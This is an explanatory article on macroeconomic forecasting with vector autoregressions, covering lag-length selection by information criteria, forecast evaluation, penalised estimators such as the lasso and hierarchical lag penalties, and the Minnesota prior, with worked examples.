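# Forecasting macroeconomic aggregates with vector autoregressions: lag length, benchmarks and which specifications forecast well

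## What is a VAR forecast, and what must the forecaster decide?

A vector autoregression (VAR) is a statistical model that predicts several time series, each from the recent past of all of them. In macroeconomics the series are aggregates such as output growth, inflation, unemployment and interest rates, which public agencies publish monthly or quarterly. A VAR contains almost no economic theory. It can use output to forecast inflation without explaining why inflation tends to follow output, as long as the statistical relation between the two stays steady enough over the next few quarters.

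Christopher Sims introduced the method to macroeconomics in *Macroeconomics and Reality* (1980), which criticized large models whose builders excluded particular variables from particular equations and said economic theory justified doing so. Sims found most of these exclusions "incredible", partly because people form expectations from whatever they happen to know. A frost in Brazil can raise American demand for coffee today, if shoppers read about it and expect prices to rise. Sims proposed letting every variable depend on past values of all the variables, and estimated such a system for the United States and West Germany with six quarterly series (money, real output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) and four past quarters of each. Sims also acknowledged that in a large model, even false restrictions can reduce forecast errors. Much later work on VAR forecasting deliberately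 exploits this.

Much of that later work comes from two econometricians, Gary Koop and Dimitris Korobilis, although no standard specification is named after them. Koop is a professor at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow. Korobilis completed his PhD there in 2010 and is now Professor of Econometrics at the University of Glasgow, according to the Adam Smith Business School's profile *Professor Dimitris Korobilis*. *Bayesian Multivariate Time Series Methods for Empirical Macroeconomics* (Koop and Korobilis, 2009) surveys Bayesian VARs, which combine the data with a prior distribution on the coefficients, and supplies computer code for practitioners.

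### A two-variable example

Let g be output growth and π inflation, both in per cent at an annual rate. A VAR with one lag, or VAR(1), might look like this (the coefficients are invented):

gₜ = 1.0 + 0.4 gₜ₋₁ − 0.1 πₜ₋₁ + shock

πₜ = 0.5 + 0.1 gₜ₋₁ + 0.7 πₜ₋₁ + shock

Suppose growth this quarter is 3.0 and inflation is 4.0. The forecaster sets future shocks to zero because they average zero. The one-step forecast of growth is 1.0 + 0.4 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.8, and that of inflation is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 + 0.7 × 4.0 = 3.6. For the quarter after next, the forecaster uses these two forecasts in place of data on the right-hand side. The growth forecast is then 1.0 + 0.72 − 0.36 = 1.36, and the inflation forecast is 0.5 + 0.18 + 2.52 = 3.20. If the forecaster repeats this step many times, the forecasts converge to about 1.3 for growth and 2.1 for inflation, the long-run averages implied by the coefficients.

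### The general model and its coefficient count

With n variables and p lags the model is a VAR(p):

yₜ = c + A₁yₜ₋₁ + A₂yₜ₋₂ + … + Aₚyₜ₋ₚ + εₜ,  εₜ ~ N(0, Σ)

Here yₜ is a column of the n variables at date t, c holds n intercepts, each Aᵢ is an n × n matrix of coefficients, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the shocks. The number p is the lag length. In the example, c contains 1.0 and 0.5, and the rows of A₁ are (0.4, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.7). For estimation it is convenient to stack all T dates, as Koop (2010), in *Forecasting with Medium and Large Bayesian VARs*, does:

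Y = XA + E

Y is T × n, and each row of X contains a one followed by the p lags of all n variables, so X has K = 1 + np columns. The coefficient matrix A therefore has K rows and n columns, or n(1 + np) entries. Cooley and LeRoy, in *Atheoretical macroeconometrics*, pointed out that an economist who estimates a VAR does not try to use theory to set any of these entries to zero. The economist uses outside knowledge only to choose the variables and the lag length.

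The count grows quickly:

| Variables (n) | Lags (p) | Coefficients per equation | Coefficients in the system | Distinct entries in Σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 39 | 6 |
| 20 | 4 | 81 | 1,620 | 210 |
| 20 | 13 | 261 | 5,220 | 210 |
| 168 | 4 | 673 | 113,064 | 14,196 |

Each extra lag adds n² coefficients. In the 20-variable system with four lags, a fifth lag costs 400, while a twenty-first variable costs 165. The data do not grow to match. Koop's 168 American series run from the first quarter of 1959 to the last quarter of 2008, which is exactly 200 observations on each. Least squares, the standard method of choosing coefficients to minimise the squared errors in the sample, can handle 13 unknowns per equation with 200 observations. It can also produce numbers for 81. With 261 or 673 it has no unique solution, because the unknowns outnumber the observations. (Thirteen lags would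 be an odd choice for quarterly data. They belong to monthly work, where fifty years supply 600 observations.)

The 81-coefficient case can be estimated without any error message, so its problem is easy to miss. Koop (2013) explains in *Using VARs and TVP-VARs with Many Macroeconomic Variables* that, with so many coefficients, the estimates end up partly fitting noise, and the model fits the sample well but forecasts poorly outside it. This is called overfitting. If growth were pure noise, a least-squares regression on 80 irrelevant predictors with 200 observations would still explain about 40 per cent of its variation in the sample, on average. With 12 irrelevant predictors the figure would be about 6 per cent, and neither regression would help to forecast the next quarter.

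A researcher can drop variables by repeated significance tests, but running many tests in sequence makes their stated error rates wrong. Shrinkage is more common in large systems. It pulls the estimated coefficients towards preset values, usually zero or one. *Bayesian Methods for Empirical Macroeconomics with Big Data* (Koop, 2017) explains the Bayesian version, which combines the least-squares estimate with the mean of the prior. The variance of the prior determines how much weight each receives. This estimate exists even when the coefficients outnumber the observations, though the choice of prior then matters much more. The best-known choice is the Minnesota prior, which shrinks the coefficients on distant lags the most.

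### Forecasting several periods ahead

The two-step calculation above produced an iterated forecast: a one-step model, fed its own output. A direct forecast uses a separate regression for each horizon h,

yₜ₊ₕ = b + B₁yₜ + … + Bₚyₜ₋ₚ₊₁ + uₜ₊ₕ

and reads off the answer in one go. The connection is easy to see in the example. Substituting the VAR(1) into itself gives two-step growth as 1.35 + 0.15 gₜ − 0.11 πₜ, which again yields 1.36. A direct regression estimates three free numbers in place of 1.35, 0.15 and −0.11. If the VAR(1) is the right model, the direct estimates will settle on the same values in a long enough sample, only less precisely. If it is the wrong model, perhaps because inflation really depends on a year of past values, iteration compounds the mistake and the direct regression partly avoids it.

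So in theory neither method is always better. *Variable Selection, Estimation and Inference for Multi-period Forecasting Problems* makes the same point, because the answer depends on the sample size, the horizon, the process behind the data and the method of choosing lags. The largest early test mostly favoured iterated forecasts. *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods* (Marcellino, Stock and Watson, 2006) used one-variable autoregressions and two-variable VARs to forecast 170 monthly American series from 1959 to 2002 at horizons of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months. In the VARs with twelve lags, direct forecasts had average squared errors 7 per cent higher than iterated ones at twelve months and 16 per cent higher at twenty-four. The exception was prices, wages and money, for which direct forecasts did better by 13 per cent at twelve months in one-variable models with only four lags.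 This advantage vanished with twelve lags, roughly as one would expect if four lags are too few for prices.

Direct forecasting also avoids the need for simulation. Under the prior that Koop (2010) uses for the largest systems, a formula gives the whole probability distribution of the one-step forecast, but no such formula exists for longer horizons. The forecaster must then either simulate many future paths, drawing new shocks at each step, or run a direct regression, as Koop does.

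### Rehearsing on past data

Forecasters test a model on past data so that they don't have to wait years to learn whether it works. They pick a past date, estimate the model using only data up to that date, record its forecast, and compare the forecast with what then happened. Then they move forward one period and repeat. In the study by Marcellino and colleagues, forecasts for January to December 1985 came from models that used data only up to December 1984. The same restriction applies to every choice the data influence, including the lag length. When Marcellino and colleagues used a statistical criterion to choose the lag length, they selected it again at each date.

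Recursive estimation starts the sample at the beginning of the data and adds one observation at a time. Rolling estimation keeps a window of fixed length, dropping the oldest observation as it adds the newest. Koop ran both from the end of 1969, with a ten-year rolling window. A rolling window discards old data that may describe a different economy, but a ten-year window leaves only 40 quarters for estimation.

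Most such exercises use today's data, which include revisions that agencies made after the forecast date, often years later. A model that uses today's figures for 1985 therefore relies on information that nobody had in 1985. Avoiding this requires vintages, which are copies of the data as they stood on a given date.

### Measuring accuracy

The usual measure of a point forecast is the mean squared forecast error (MSFE). For N forecasts at horizon h,

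MSFE = (1/N) Σₜ (observed yₜ₊ₕ − forecast of yₜ₊ₕ made at t)²

Squaring makes one error of 4 points count as much as sixteen errors of 1 point. The MSFE also depends on the units and on how turbulent the period was, so researchers usually divide the model's MSFE by that of a benchmark, which is a simpler or standard forecast. A ratio below one, called the relative MSFE, means the model was more accurate than the benchmark.

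Koop's results for output growth one quarter ahead show how this ratio reveals overfitting. One of the competitors was a factor model, a three-variable VAR with three extra predictors that summarise the other 165 series. Each equation has 16 coefficients with one lag of the extra predictors and 25 with four. The benchmark was a random walk, which forecasts no change from the latest value. When the model was estimated on the full history to date, the relative MSFE was 0.64 for the shorter version and 0.77 for the longer one. On ten-year windows, which contain only 40 quarters, the figures were 1.03 and 3.10, so the nine additional coefficients per equation roughly tripled the MSFE.

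MSFE ignores how sure the forecaster was. A Bayesian VAR produces a full probability density for the future value, and the log predictive likelihood scores that density at the outcome:

Σₜ log p(yₜ₊ₕ = observed value | data up to t)

A higher log score is better. Suppose two normal forecasts of growth both have a mean of 2.0, but one has a standard deviation of 1 and the other 3. If growth is 2.5, the narrow forecast scores −1.04 and the wide one −2.03. If growth is 6.0, the narrow forecast scores −8.92 and the wide one −2.91. Both forecasts have the same squared error, 0.25 in the first quarter and 16 in the second. Over the two quarters together, the wide forecast scores about five points higher because the narrow one gave almost no probability to growth near 6 per cent.

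Gaps like this also occur in real exercises, and they can come from too much spread as well as too little. Koop forecast the consumer price index with all 168 variables under two versions of the Minnesota prior. The relative MSFEs were fairly close, at 0.28 and 0.33, but the log predictive likelihoods were −184.78 and −322.27. Over 156 quarters, that gap means the better model gave the actual outcome about 2.4 times as much probability density in a typical quarter. Koop attributed the difference to how Σ was estimated. The worse model had to estimate all 14,196 of its entries and produced needlessly wide densities, while the better one estimated only the 168 variances on the diagonal, by a simple method.

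### Levels, growth rates and differences

Real GDP, the price level and the money stock trend upwards, so their averages change from one decade to the next. Much of the theory behind estimation and lag selection assumes stationary series, whose mean and variability are constant over time. Forecasters therefore usually transform the data. Marcellino and colleagues took logarithms of quantities and price indexes, left interest rates and unemployment rates in their original units, and then differenced each series as many times as needed to make it stationary. The difference of a logarithm is approximately a growth rate. If quarterly GDP rises from 20,000 to 20,100, for example, the log difference is about 0.005, or about 2 per cent a year. Forecasters then add the predicted changes to the last observed value to get a forecast of the level.

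A series is I(0) if it needs no differencing, I(1) if it needs to be differenced once, and I(2) if it needs to be differenced twice. Practitioners disagree about whether to difference the log price level once, which gives inflation, or twice, which gives the change in inflation. Koop (2010) forecasts the change in inflation under the heading of consumer prices. The alternative is to leave the series in log levels, as Sims did, with a time trend in each equation. The choice between levels and differences also affects shrinkage. A forecaster who works with levels normally shrinks the coefficient on a series' own first lag towards one, whereas Koop, working with differenced data, shrank every coefficient towards zero.

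Two public datasets have made these conventions easier to share. McCracken and Ng (2016) assembled *FRED-MD*, a large monthly database of American series updated from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, so that researchers could compare methods on common data and stop managing revisions by hand. It lacked GDP and the other quarterly national accounts series. McCracken and Ng (2021) filled that gap with *FRED-QD*, which has 248 quarterly series, most of them starting in 1959. They counted 128 series in the monthly set. Both datasets supply untransformed data and a code for the suggested transformation of each series. The quarterly set has seven codes: no change, first difference, second difference, logarithm, first difference of the logarithm, second difference of the logarithm, and change in the percentage growth rate.

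The codes are defaults that a user can override. McCracken and Ng used factor models to compare forecasts made with the default codes and forecasts made with codes they derived from statistical tests for non-stationarity. The default codes gave better forecasts more often for real and financial series, but the test-based codes typically did better for prices. The result for prices is consistent with other findings they cite that inflation forecasts improve when the model uses inflation itself rather than its change. A researcher who accepts the defaults for prices may therefore be making every model in the comparison less accurate.

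The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *FRED-MD and FRED-QD* page also offers monthly vintages, or snapshots of the data, going back to August 1999 for the monthly set and May 2018 for the quarterly one. They preserve the gaps that a forecaster faced at the time. In the July 2019 snapshot of FRED-QD, 41 series had no second-quarter figure yet, compared with 18 in August and none in September.

### The choices that remain

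Once the data are clean and a scoring rule is chosen, the forecaster still has to choose the lag length. Four quarterly lags cover a year, and Sims found four acceptable when tested against eight in a six-variable system. That result may not hold for larger systems, because each extra lag adds n² coefficients to a system of n variables. The forecaster must also decide how much to shrink the coefficients and towards what values. These decisions have to be made together with the lag length, because distant lags do much less harm to the forecast when the prior keeps their coefficients close to zero.

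In choosing variables, the forecaster must weigh the information lost by omitting a useful predictor against the extra coefficients to estimate with each added variable. The forecaster must also decide how to handle changes in the economy over time. Koop and Korobilis note that the American economy of the 1960s and 1970s behaved differently from that of the 1980s and 1990s, and that many economies became less volatile in the 1980s. A forecaster can ignore such changes, shorten the sample, or let the coefficients or the size of the shocks vary. Koop (2017) reports that in many macroeconomic datasets the size of the shocks changes more than the coefficients do, so it may be better to use extra parameters to let the size of the shocks vary.

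The choice of benchmark can change how good a forecast looks, though it doesn't change the forecast. A VAR with a relative MSFE of 0.80 looks good against a random walk, but poor against a one-variable autoregression whose MSFE relative to the same random walk is 0.75 on the same data.

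## How do classical methods choose the lag length, and where do they break down?

Sims settled on four lags after testing them against eight. Forecasters who estimate a VAR by least squares now usually rely on an information criterion, a formula that adds a penalty for extra coefficients to a measure of how badly the model fits. The forecaster sets a maximum lag length, estimates the VAR with every lag length up to that maximum on the same T dates, and keeps the one with the lowest score. Webb, in *Toward More Accurate Macroeconomic Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* (1985), was already arguing that a clear-cut rule for lag lengths would improve VAR forecasts. Three criteria are standard:

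Akaike: AIC(p) = ln|Σ̂ₚ| + 2 · n²p/T

Hannan-Quinn: HQ(p) = ln|Σ̂ₚ| + 2 ln(ln T) · n²p/T

Schwarz: BIC(p) = ln|Σ̂ₚ| + ln T · n²p/T

Σ̂ₚ is the covariance matrix of the residuals from a VAR(p), and its determinant |Σ̂ₚ| summarizes the size of the residuals across all n equations in one number. Adding a lag never raises that number, so without a penalty the criteria would always select the longest model. The penalty depends on n²p, the number of lag coefficients. With T = 200, the multiplier on n²p is 2 for AIC, about 3.3 for Hannan-Quinn and about 5.3 for BIC. BIC never selects more lags than AIC when there are eight or more observations.

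Here is an invented case with three variables and 200 observations:

| Lags | ln\|Σ̂ₚ\| | AIC | Hannan-Quinn | BIC | Likelihood-ratio statistic for the last lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.00 | −1.91 | −1.85 | **−1.76** | |
| 2 | −2.20 | −2.02 | **−1.90** | −1.72 | 40 |
| 3 | −2.32 | **−2.05** | −1.87 | −1.60 | 24 |
| 4 | −2.38 | −2.02 | −1.78 | −1.43 | 12 |

The same data yield one lag under BIC, two under Hannan-Quinn and three under AIC.

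The last column belongs to an older method, the sequential likelihood-ratio test. The manual for the statistics package Stata describes the usual procedure: start with the longest model, test whether all the coefficients on its last lag are zero, and shorten the model until a test rejects. The statistic is

LR(p) = T (ln|Σ̂ₚ₋₁| − ln|Σ̂ₚ|)

and in large samples it follows a chi-squared distribution with n² degrees of freedom if the last lag is irrelevant. With three variables the 5 per cent critical value is 16.9. The fourth lag, at 12, falls short and the third, at 24, does not, so the test also selects three lags. Its error rate is higher than 5 per cent, because the forecaster runs several tests. If the true lag length is two and the search starts at eight, there are six chances to keep an irrelevant lag, and the probability of doing so at least once is about 26 per cent.

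Comparing two lag lengths with an information criterion is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test whose critical value is set by the criterion's penalty for extra parameters. In a VAR with n variables, adding one lag lowers AIC if the likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds 2n², which is 18 with three variables. With the same three variables and 200 observations, the threshold for BIC is about 48.

### The true lag length and the best one for forecasting

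Suppose the data come from a VAR with a finite number of lags. The likelihood-ratio statistic for an irrelevant lag averages about n², however long the sample is. AIC keeps the lag if the statistic exceeds 2n², a threshold that doesn't grow with the sample either, so there is always some chance of keeping an irrelevant lag. BIC's threshold, n² ln T, grows without limit, so that chance goes to zero. A lag that matters lowers ln|Σ̂ₚ| by a roughly fixed amount, so its statistic grows in proportion to T and eventually exceeds any threshold that grows more slowly. BIC therefore selects the true lag length in a long enough sample. So does Hannan-Quinn, whose threshold grows very slowly but just fast enough to exclude irrelevant lags.

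AIC's tendency to pick too many lags is easy to exaggerate. In a very long sample, the chance that adding one irrelevant lag improves the AIC is about 16 per cent with one variable, 3.5 per cent with three, and negligible with twenty. AIC's serious problems in large systems come from short samples.

The true lag length may not give the best forecasts. Leaving out a lag that matters biases the forecast, but including it means estimating n more coefficients in each equation, where n is the number of variables. With T observations, this raises the variance of the one-step forecast error by a proportion of roughly n/T, or about 1.5 per cent for three variables and 200 observations. If knowing the third lag's coefficients exactly would cut the variance by only 1 per cent, leaving that lag out gives better forecasts, even though it belongs in the true model.

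This trade-off also explains the 2 in AIC. Adding a lag of pure noise lowers the in-sample residual variance by about n/T and raises the out-of-sample error variance by about n/T. A penalty of 2n/T per equation offsets the first effect and accounts for the second. AIC is thus meant to estimate forecast accuracy, whereas BIC is meant to identify the true model.

There may also be no true lag length to find. *Misspecification-Robust Shrinkage and Selection for VAR Forecasts and IRFs* (González-Casasús and Schorfheide, 2025) treats a VAR with finitely many lags as an approximation to a process with infinitely many. Choosing the lag length p then only involves trading bias against estimation error, and the best p grows with the sample size.

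### What goes wrong in larger systems

The criteria judge all n² coefficients on a lag together, so the hurdle for each additional lag depends heavily on the size of the system. Dividing the penalty by n shows how far the average residual variance must fall (strictly, the geometric average that the determinant implies). The required fall in its logarithm is 2n/T for AIC and n ln T/T for BIC. With T = 200:

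| Rule | 3 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio test at 5% | 3% | 11% |
| AIC | 3% | 18% |
| Hannan-Quinn | 5% | 28% |
| BIC | 8% | 41% |

Adding a second or third lag of macroeconomic data would rarely cut the residual variance of twenty equations by 41 per cent. Perhaps 15 of the 400 coefficients on the second lag are worth including, but the forecaster must include all 400 or none, and BIC will normally reject them all. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (2025) reports that BIC and Hannan-Quinn need large samples to find the correct lag length in larger systems.

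AIC and the likelihood-ratio test go wrong in the opposite direction. The n/T approximation for the effect of a noise lag holds only when the coefficients are few relative to the observations. In the 20-variable system each equation already has 1 + 20p coefficients, which leaves 199 − 20p degrees of freedom. Twenty irrelevant predictors use up 20 of them, and so reduce the residual variance by about

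20 / (199 − 20p)

on average. Moving from one lag to two gives a spurious improvement of 11 per cent, already about enough to pass the likelihood-ratio test. From four lags to five it is 17 per cent, just under AIC's threshold, and from five to six it is 20 per cent, which passes. BIC's threshold holds until the move from eight lags to nine, where noise alone cuts the residual variance by about 51 per cent.

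These figures are approximate because they treat each equation's variance separately. The determinant falls somewhat faster, so the crossing can come a lag earlier. A gain that exceeds the penalty at one lag is also not enough for the longer model to be selected, because its total gain must offset the penalties on all the earlier lags too. If the data contain no dynamics, the same approximation puts AIC's total gain from eight lags at 32.6 and its total penalty at 32, so the eight-lag model has a slightly better AIC than the correct model, which has no lags. BIC fails completely at nine lags because only 19 degrees of freedom remain for 20 equations. The residual covariance matrix then has a determinant of zero, and every criterion equals minus infinity.

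The maximum lag length can therefore determine which lag length is selected, though many users treat it as a formality. On the same data, a search might select one lag when the maximum is four (the default in Stata) and nine lags when the maximum is nine.

### Simulations and forecasts

In the early simulations of Lütkepohl (1985), *Comparison of Criteria for Estimating the Order of a Vector Autoregressive Process*, BIC chose the correct lag length most often and gave the smallest mean squared forecast error in samples of the usual size. The simulated processes were few and stylised, with two or three variables, so the result is weak evidence about a system of twenty.

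Using actual data, Hafer and Sheehan (1989) found in *The sensitivity of VAR forecasts to alternative lag structures* that models with relatively short lags were more accurate on average. Ozcicek and McMillin, in a later study of lag selection, cite the same work for the finding that accuracy varies substantially with the lag length. A forecaster therefore cannot assume that any reasonable lag length will forecast well, even in a conventional small VAR.

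The most extensive of these simulation studies is Ivanov and Kilian (2005), *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection For VAR Impulse Response Analysis*. It evaluates impulse responses, which trace how each variable reacts over time to a one-off shock, rather than forecasts. The figures below come from an earlier version, Ivanov and Kilian (2001), *A Practitioner's Guide to Lag Order Selection for Vector Autoregressions*, which used eleven datasets from published studies, with two to seven variables each. Ivanov and Kilian fitted models with known lag lengths to these datasets (two, four or six lags for quarterly data, four to ten for monthly data), treated each fitted model as the truth, and drew 5,000 artificial samples for each of 180 combinations of model and sample size. They searched up to eight lags in quarterly data and twelve in monthly data.

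The table gives the mean squared error of the impulse responses from ordinary VARs, divided by the error of a forecaster who knows the true lag length:

| Sample | AIC | Hannan-Quinn | BIC | Likelihood-ratio test at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 quarters | 1.76 | 1.18 | 0.79 | 2.42 |
| 120 quarters | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.84 |
| 200 quarters | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.17 | 1.59 |
| 240 months | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.28 |
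| 600 months | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.38 | 1.12 |

With 80 quarters of data, BIC did better than using the true lag length, because it picked too few lags and so reduced estimation error. In larger samples, picking too few lags hurt accuracy, and with 600 months of data BIC's error was 38 per cent higher than with the true lag length. Ivanov and Kilian recommended AIC for monthly VARs, Hannan-Quinn for quarterly VARs with at least 120 quarters of data, and BIC for shorter quarterly samples. They advised against the sequential tests altogether. The published article repeats the recommendations about the three criteria.

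These recommendations do not carry over directly to forecasting, as Ivanov and Kilian acknowledged. Impulse responses several years out depend on products of many coefficients, and a model with too few lags may not be able to reproduce their shape. Kilian (2001), in *Impulse response analysis in vector autoregressions with unknown lag order*, found that too few and too many lags have strongly asymmetric effects on impulse responses and long-run forecasts, and that models with too few often understate the dynamics. That is a reason to allow more lags at long horizons, but one quarter ahead, the lower estimation error from using fewer lags matters more.

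The choice of criterion matters far more when the system is large. In *VARX-L*, Nicholson, Matteson and Bien (2017) forecast 20 quarterly American series from up to four lags of those series and of 20 other predictors. Over the 60 quarters from late 1992 to 2007, the model chosen by AIC had a mean squared error 5.02 times that of the sample mean, which predicts that each series will equal its past average. The ratio was 0.95 for the BIC model and 0.78 for the best penalised model. In a four-variable VAR for Canada, the ratios were 0.92 for AIC, 0.88 for BIC and about 0.85 for the best penalised model.

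### Penalties that select lags during estimation

One alternative is to let the lag length p differ across variables and equations. There is little economic reason why the equation for output should include exactly as many lags of the exchange rate as of output itself. Trying every combination is impractical, because if each of 20 equations can have one to four lags, there are about 1.1 trillion possible models. Penalised estimators avoid this search by including the penalty in the estimation itself.

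The best-known penalty method is the lasso, which minimises the squared residuals plus λ times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. It shrinks every coefficient and sets many to exactly zero. The forecaster usually tries several values of λ on past data and keeps the one that forecast best. The plain lasso treats a coefficient on lag 12 like one on lag 1, so it can drop the first lag and keep the twelfth. In *Large Vector Auto Regressions*, Song and Bickel (2011) penalised distant lags more heavily by multiplying the penalty on lag p by pᵅ, where α sets how fast it rises. They also allowed a variable's own lags to have a different penalty from the lags of other variables. This favours recent lags, but it can still keep a distant lag while dropping a more recent one, and the forecaster has to tune α as well as λ.

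Nicholson, Wilms and colleagues (2018), in *High Dimensional Forecasting via Interpretable Vector Autoregression*, built the order into the penalty. In its simplest version, the estimator minimises

½ Σₜ ‖yₜ − c − A₁yₜ₋₁ − … − Aₚyₜ₋ₚ‖² + λ Σᵢ (‖aᵢ,₁:ₚ‖ + ‖aᵢ,₂:ₚ‖ + … + ‖aᵢ,ₚ:ₚ‖)

where aᵢ,₂:ₚ, for example, collects all the coefficients in equation i from lag 2 to lag p, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. The groups are nested. A coefficient on lag 1 appears only in the first, a coefficient on lag 2 in the first two, and a coefficient on lag p in all p of them, so distant lags are penalised repeatedly. Because each term is a square root and not a square, the minimum can set a whole group to zero. When it sets the group that starts at lag 3 to zero, every later lag in that equation goes too.

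For example, suppose one predictor has three lags, uncorrelated with one another and scaled so that the least-squares coefficients are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and λ is 0.15. The calculation starts with the smallest group, the third lag alone, whose coefficient becomes zero because it is below 0.15. The group of lags 2 and 3 now has length 0.20, and shortening it by 0.15 leaves 0.05 on lag 2. The group of all three lags then has length 0.304, and shortening it by 0.15 gives final coefficients of about 0.15, 0.03 and 0. The plain lasso gives similar coefficients of 0.15, 0.05 and 0.

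If the least-squares coefficients are reversed to 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, the lasso keeps lags 2 and 3. The hierarchical penalty sets all three to zero, because the evidence for the distant lag is too weak for its coefficient to remain nonzero after three rounds of shrinkage. This is sensible if recent data are usually more informative, but a poor choice for data that still contain a seasonal pattern, where the same quarter of last year may matter more than last quarter.

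Nicholson and colleagues offered two looser versions. With the "own-other" penalty, a variable's own past can enter at one more lag than the other variables' past. The "elementwise" penalty gives each pair of variables its own maximum lag. All three versions still require the forecaster to set an overall maximum, but the choice matters much less than it does for AIC. In simulations with ten variables and a true maximum of five lags, they raised the permitted maximum as far as 50. The hierarchical methods remained the most accurate at every maximum from five upwards, while the lasso deteriorated substantially and AIC did worse than BIC.

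Another of their simulations shows that using the true lag length may do little to improve forecasts. They fitted a 40-variable, four-lag model to American data and generated samples of 195 observations from it, so all four lags mattered. Even when they considered at most four lags, the VAR chosen by AIC had a mean squared forecast error of 1.63, against 0.89 for the sample mean, 0.61 for BIC and 0.44 for the own-other penalty.

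The forecasts of actual data used 40 of Koop's quarterly series, transformed to be stationary and scaled to have a variance of one. Nicholson and colleagues chose λ on data from 1977 to 1992 and compared forecasts from the fourth quarter of 1992 to the end of 2007, on rolling windows with at most four lags. The average MSFEs were:

| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
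|---|---|---|---|
| Own-other penalty | 0.494 | 0.626 | 0.643 |
| Elementwise penalty | 0.501 | 0.621 | 0.638 |
| Lag-weighted lasso | 0.507 | 0.633 | 0.638 |
| Lasso | 0.510 | 0.633 | 0.651 |
| VAR selected by BIC | 0.653 | 0.659 | 0.663 |
| Sample mean | 0.653 | 0.659 | 0.663 |
| VAR selected by AIC | 3.778 | 4.162 | 4.485 |

Both failures from the 20-variable calculation appear here. AIC always selected three lags, the most that least squares could handle in those windows, while BIC always selected none, which is why its row matches the sample mean. The own-other penalty reduced the one-quarter-ahead forecast error by 24 per cent relative to the mean. The plain lasso achieved about nine-tenths of that reduction, so most of the gain came from shrinking the coefficients and little from the ordering of the lags. At eight quarters ahead, the own-other penalty's advantage over the mean had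 fallen to 3 per cent.

The results for individual series were more mixed. When Nicholson and colleagues used all 168 variables, the one-quarter-ahead error for GDP growth was 0.276 with either the elementwise penalty or the lag-weighted lasso, compared with 0.319 for the sample mean. For consumer prices, the error was 0.762 with the elementwise penalty and 0.911 for the sample mean. For the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main policy rate, a no-change forecast had a one-quarter-ahead error of 0.099, compared with 0.113 for the best penalised model.

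## How does the Minnesota prior reduce the need to choose a lag length?

Song and Bickel's lag-weighted lasso shrinks distant lags more than recent ones. Bayesian forecasters had been doing something similar since about 1980 with the Minnesota prior. Litterman (1986) explained in *Forecasting With Bayesian Vector Autoregressions* that a forecaster who stops at four lags treats the coefficient on lag 4 as completely unknown and the coefficient on lag 5 as certainly zero, which hardly anyone believes. Forecasters limit the lag length because they expect recent values to be more informative than old ones, but they expect the difference to be gradual. Litterman therefore advised including as many lags as the computer could handle, with a prior that keeps the coefficients on longer lags closer to zero.

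Litterman illustrated the advantage with a simulation that used six predictors in place of lags. He drew the coefficient on predictor j from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1/j, so later predictors usually mattered less. With 31 observations, and predictors that explained 27 per cent of the variation, the best least-squares regression used only the first two predictors. The mean squared error of its coefficients was still 46 per cent higher than that of a Bayesian estimate with all six. When significance tests determined the number of predictors, the error was 83 per cent higher than that of the Bayesian estimate.

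The Bayesian method had an unfair advantage, because its prior was the distribution that had generated the coefficients. When Litterman made the prior variance four times too large, the method's error rose by 37 per cent but stayed below every least-squares result. The prior mattered much less when the predictors explained 97 per cent of the variation, where least squares with all six predictors was only 4 per cent worse than the Bayesian method.

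### The mean and standard deviation of each coefficient

The Minnesota prior gives every lag coefficient its own normal distribution. For data in levels, the mean is one for a variable's own first lag and zero for all other lag coefficients, so under the prior alone each series follows a random walk. For growth rates, the mean is usually zero for all lag coefficients. The intercept has a flat or very loose prior.

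The standard deviation determines how far the data can move a coefficient from its prior mean. For lag ℓ of variable j in the equation for variable i, it is

(γθ/ℓ) × (σᵢ/σⱼ)

The tightness γ sets the overall strength of shrinkage, with smaller values shrinking more (the opposite of λ in the lasso). The cross-variable factor θ equals one for a variable's own lags and is usually smaller for the lags of other variables, because a series' own past tends to predict it better. In his early experiments, Litterman set γ to 0.2 and used a θ of 0.2 for other variables' lags. Dividing by ℓ shrinks the coefficients on longer lags more.

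The ratio σᵢ/σⱼ corrects for units, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the residuals from a one-variable autoregression for series i. Suppose σ is 0.5 points for an interest rate and 3 points for output growth. The prior standard deviation is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5/3, or about 0.007, for the first lag of growth in the interest-rate equation, and 0.2 × 0.2 × 3/0.5 = 0.24 for the first lag of the interest rate in the growth equation. Without the correction, measuring GDP in dollars instead of billions of dollars would change the forecasts.

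### What happens to thirteen lags

A forecaster can apply this prior with ordinary least squares, by adding artificial observations to the data. Karlsson (2012), in *Forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressions*, shows that a normal prior with mean m and standard deviation s on a coefficient a is equivalent to one extra observation,

(σ/s)m = (σ/s)a + error

where the error has the same standard deviation σ as the equation's shocks. If σ is 1 and γ is 0.2, the prior standard deviation on a variable's own thirteenth lag is 0.2/13, or about 0.015. The artificial observation therefore has 0 as its outcome, 65 in the column for lag 13 and zeros in every other column. For lag 4 the entry is 20, and for lag 1 it is 5.

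Suppose a forecaster has 400 months of growth rates, with lagged values that have a variance of one and are uncorrelated with one another, and least squares gives a coefficient of 0.10 at some lag. This estimate is the sum of the products of outcome and predictor, 40, divided by the predictor's sum of squares, 400. At lag 13, the artificial observation adds 65² = 4,225 to the sum of squares, which shrinks the estimate to 40/4,625, or about 0.009. The same least-squares estimate would shrink to 0.05 at lag 4 and 0.094 at lag 1.

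The table gives the weight on the least-squares estimate in this example. The rest goes to the prior mean.

| Lag | Prior s.d., own lag | Weight on data | Prior s.d., another variable's lag | Weight on data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 94% | 0.040 | 39% |
| 2 | 0.100 | 80% | 0.020 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.050 | 50% | 0.010 | 4% |
| 8 | 0.025 | 20% | 0.005 | 1% |
| 13 | 0.015 | 9% | 0.003 | 0.4% |

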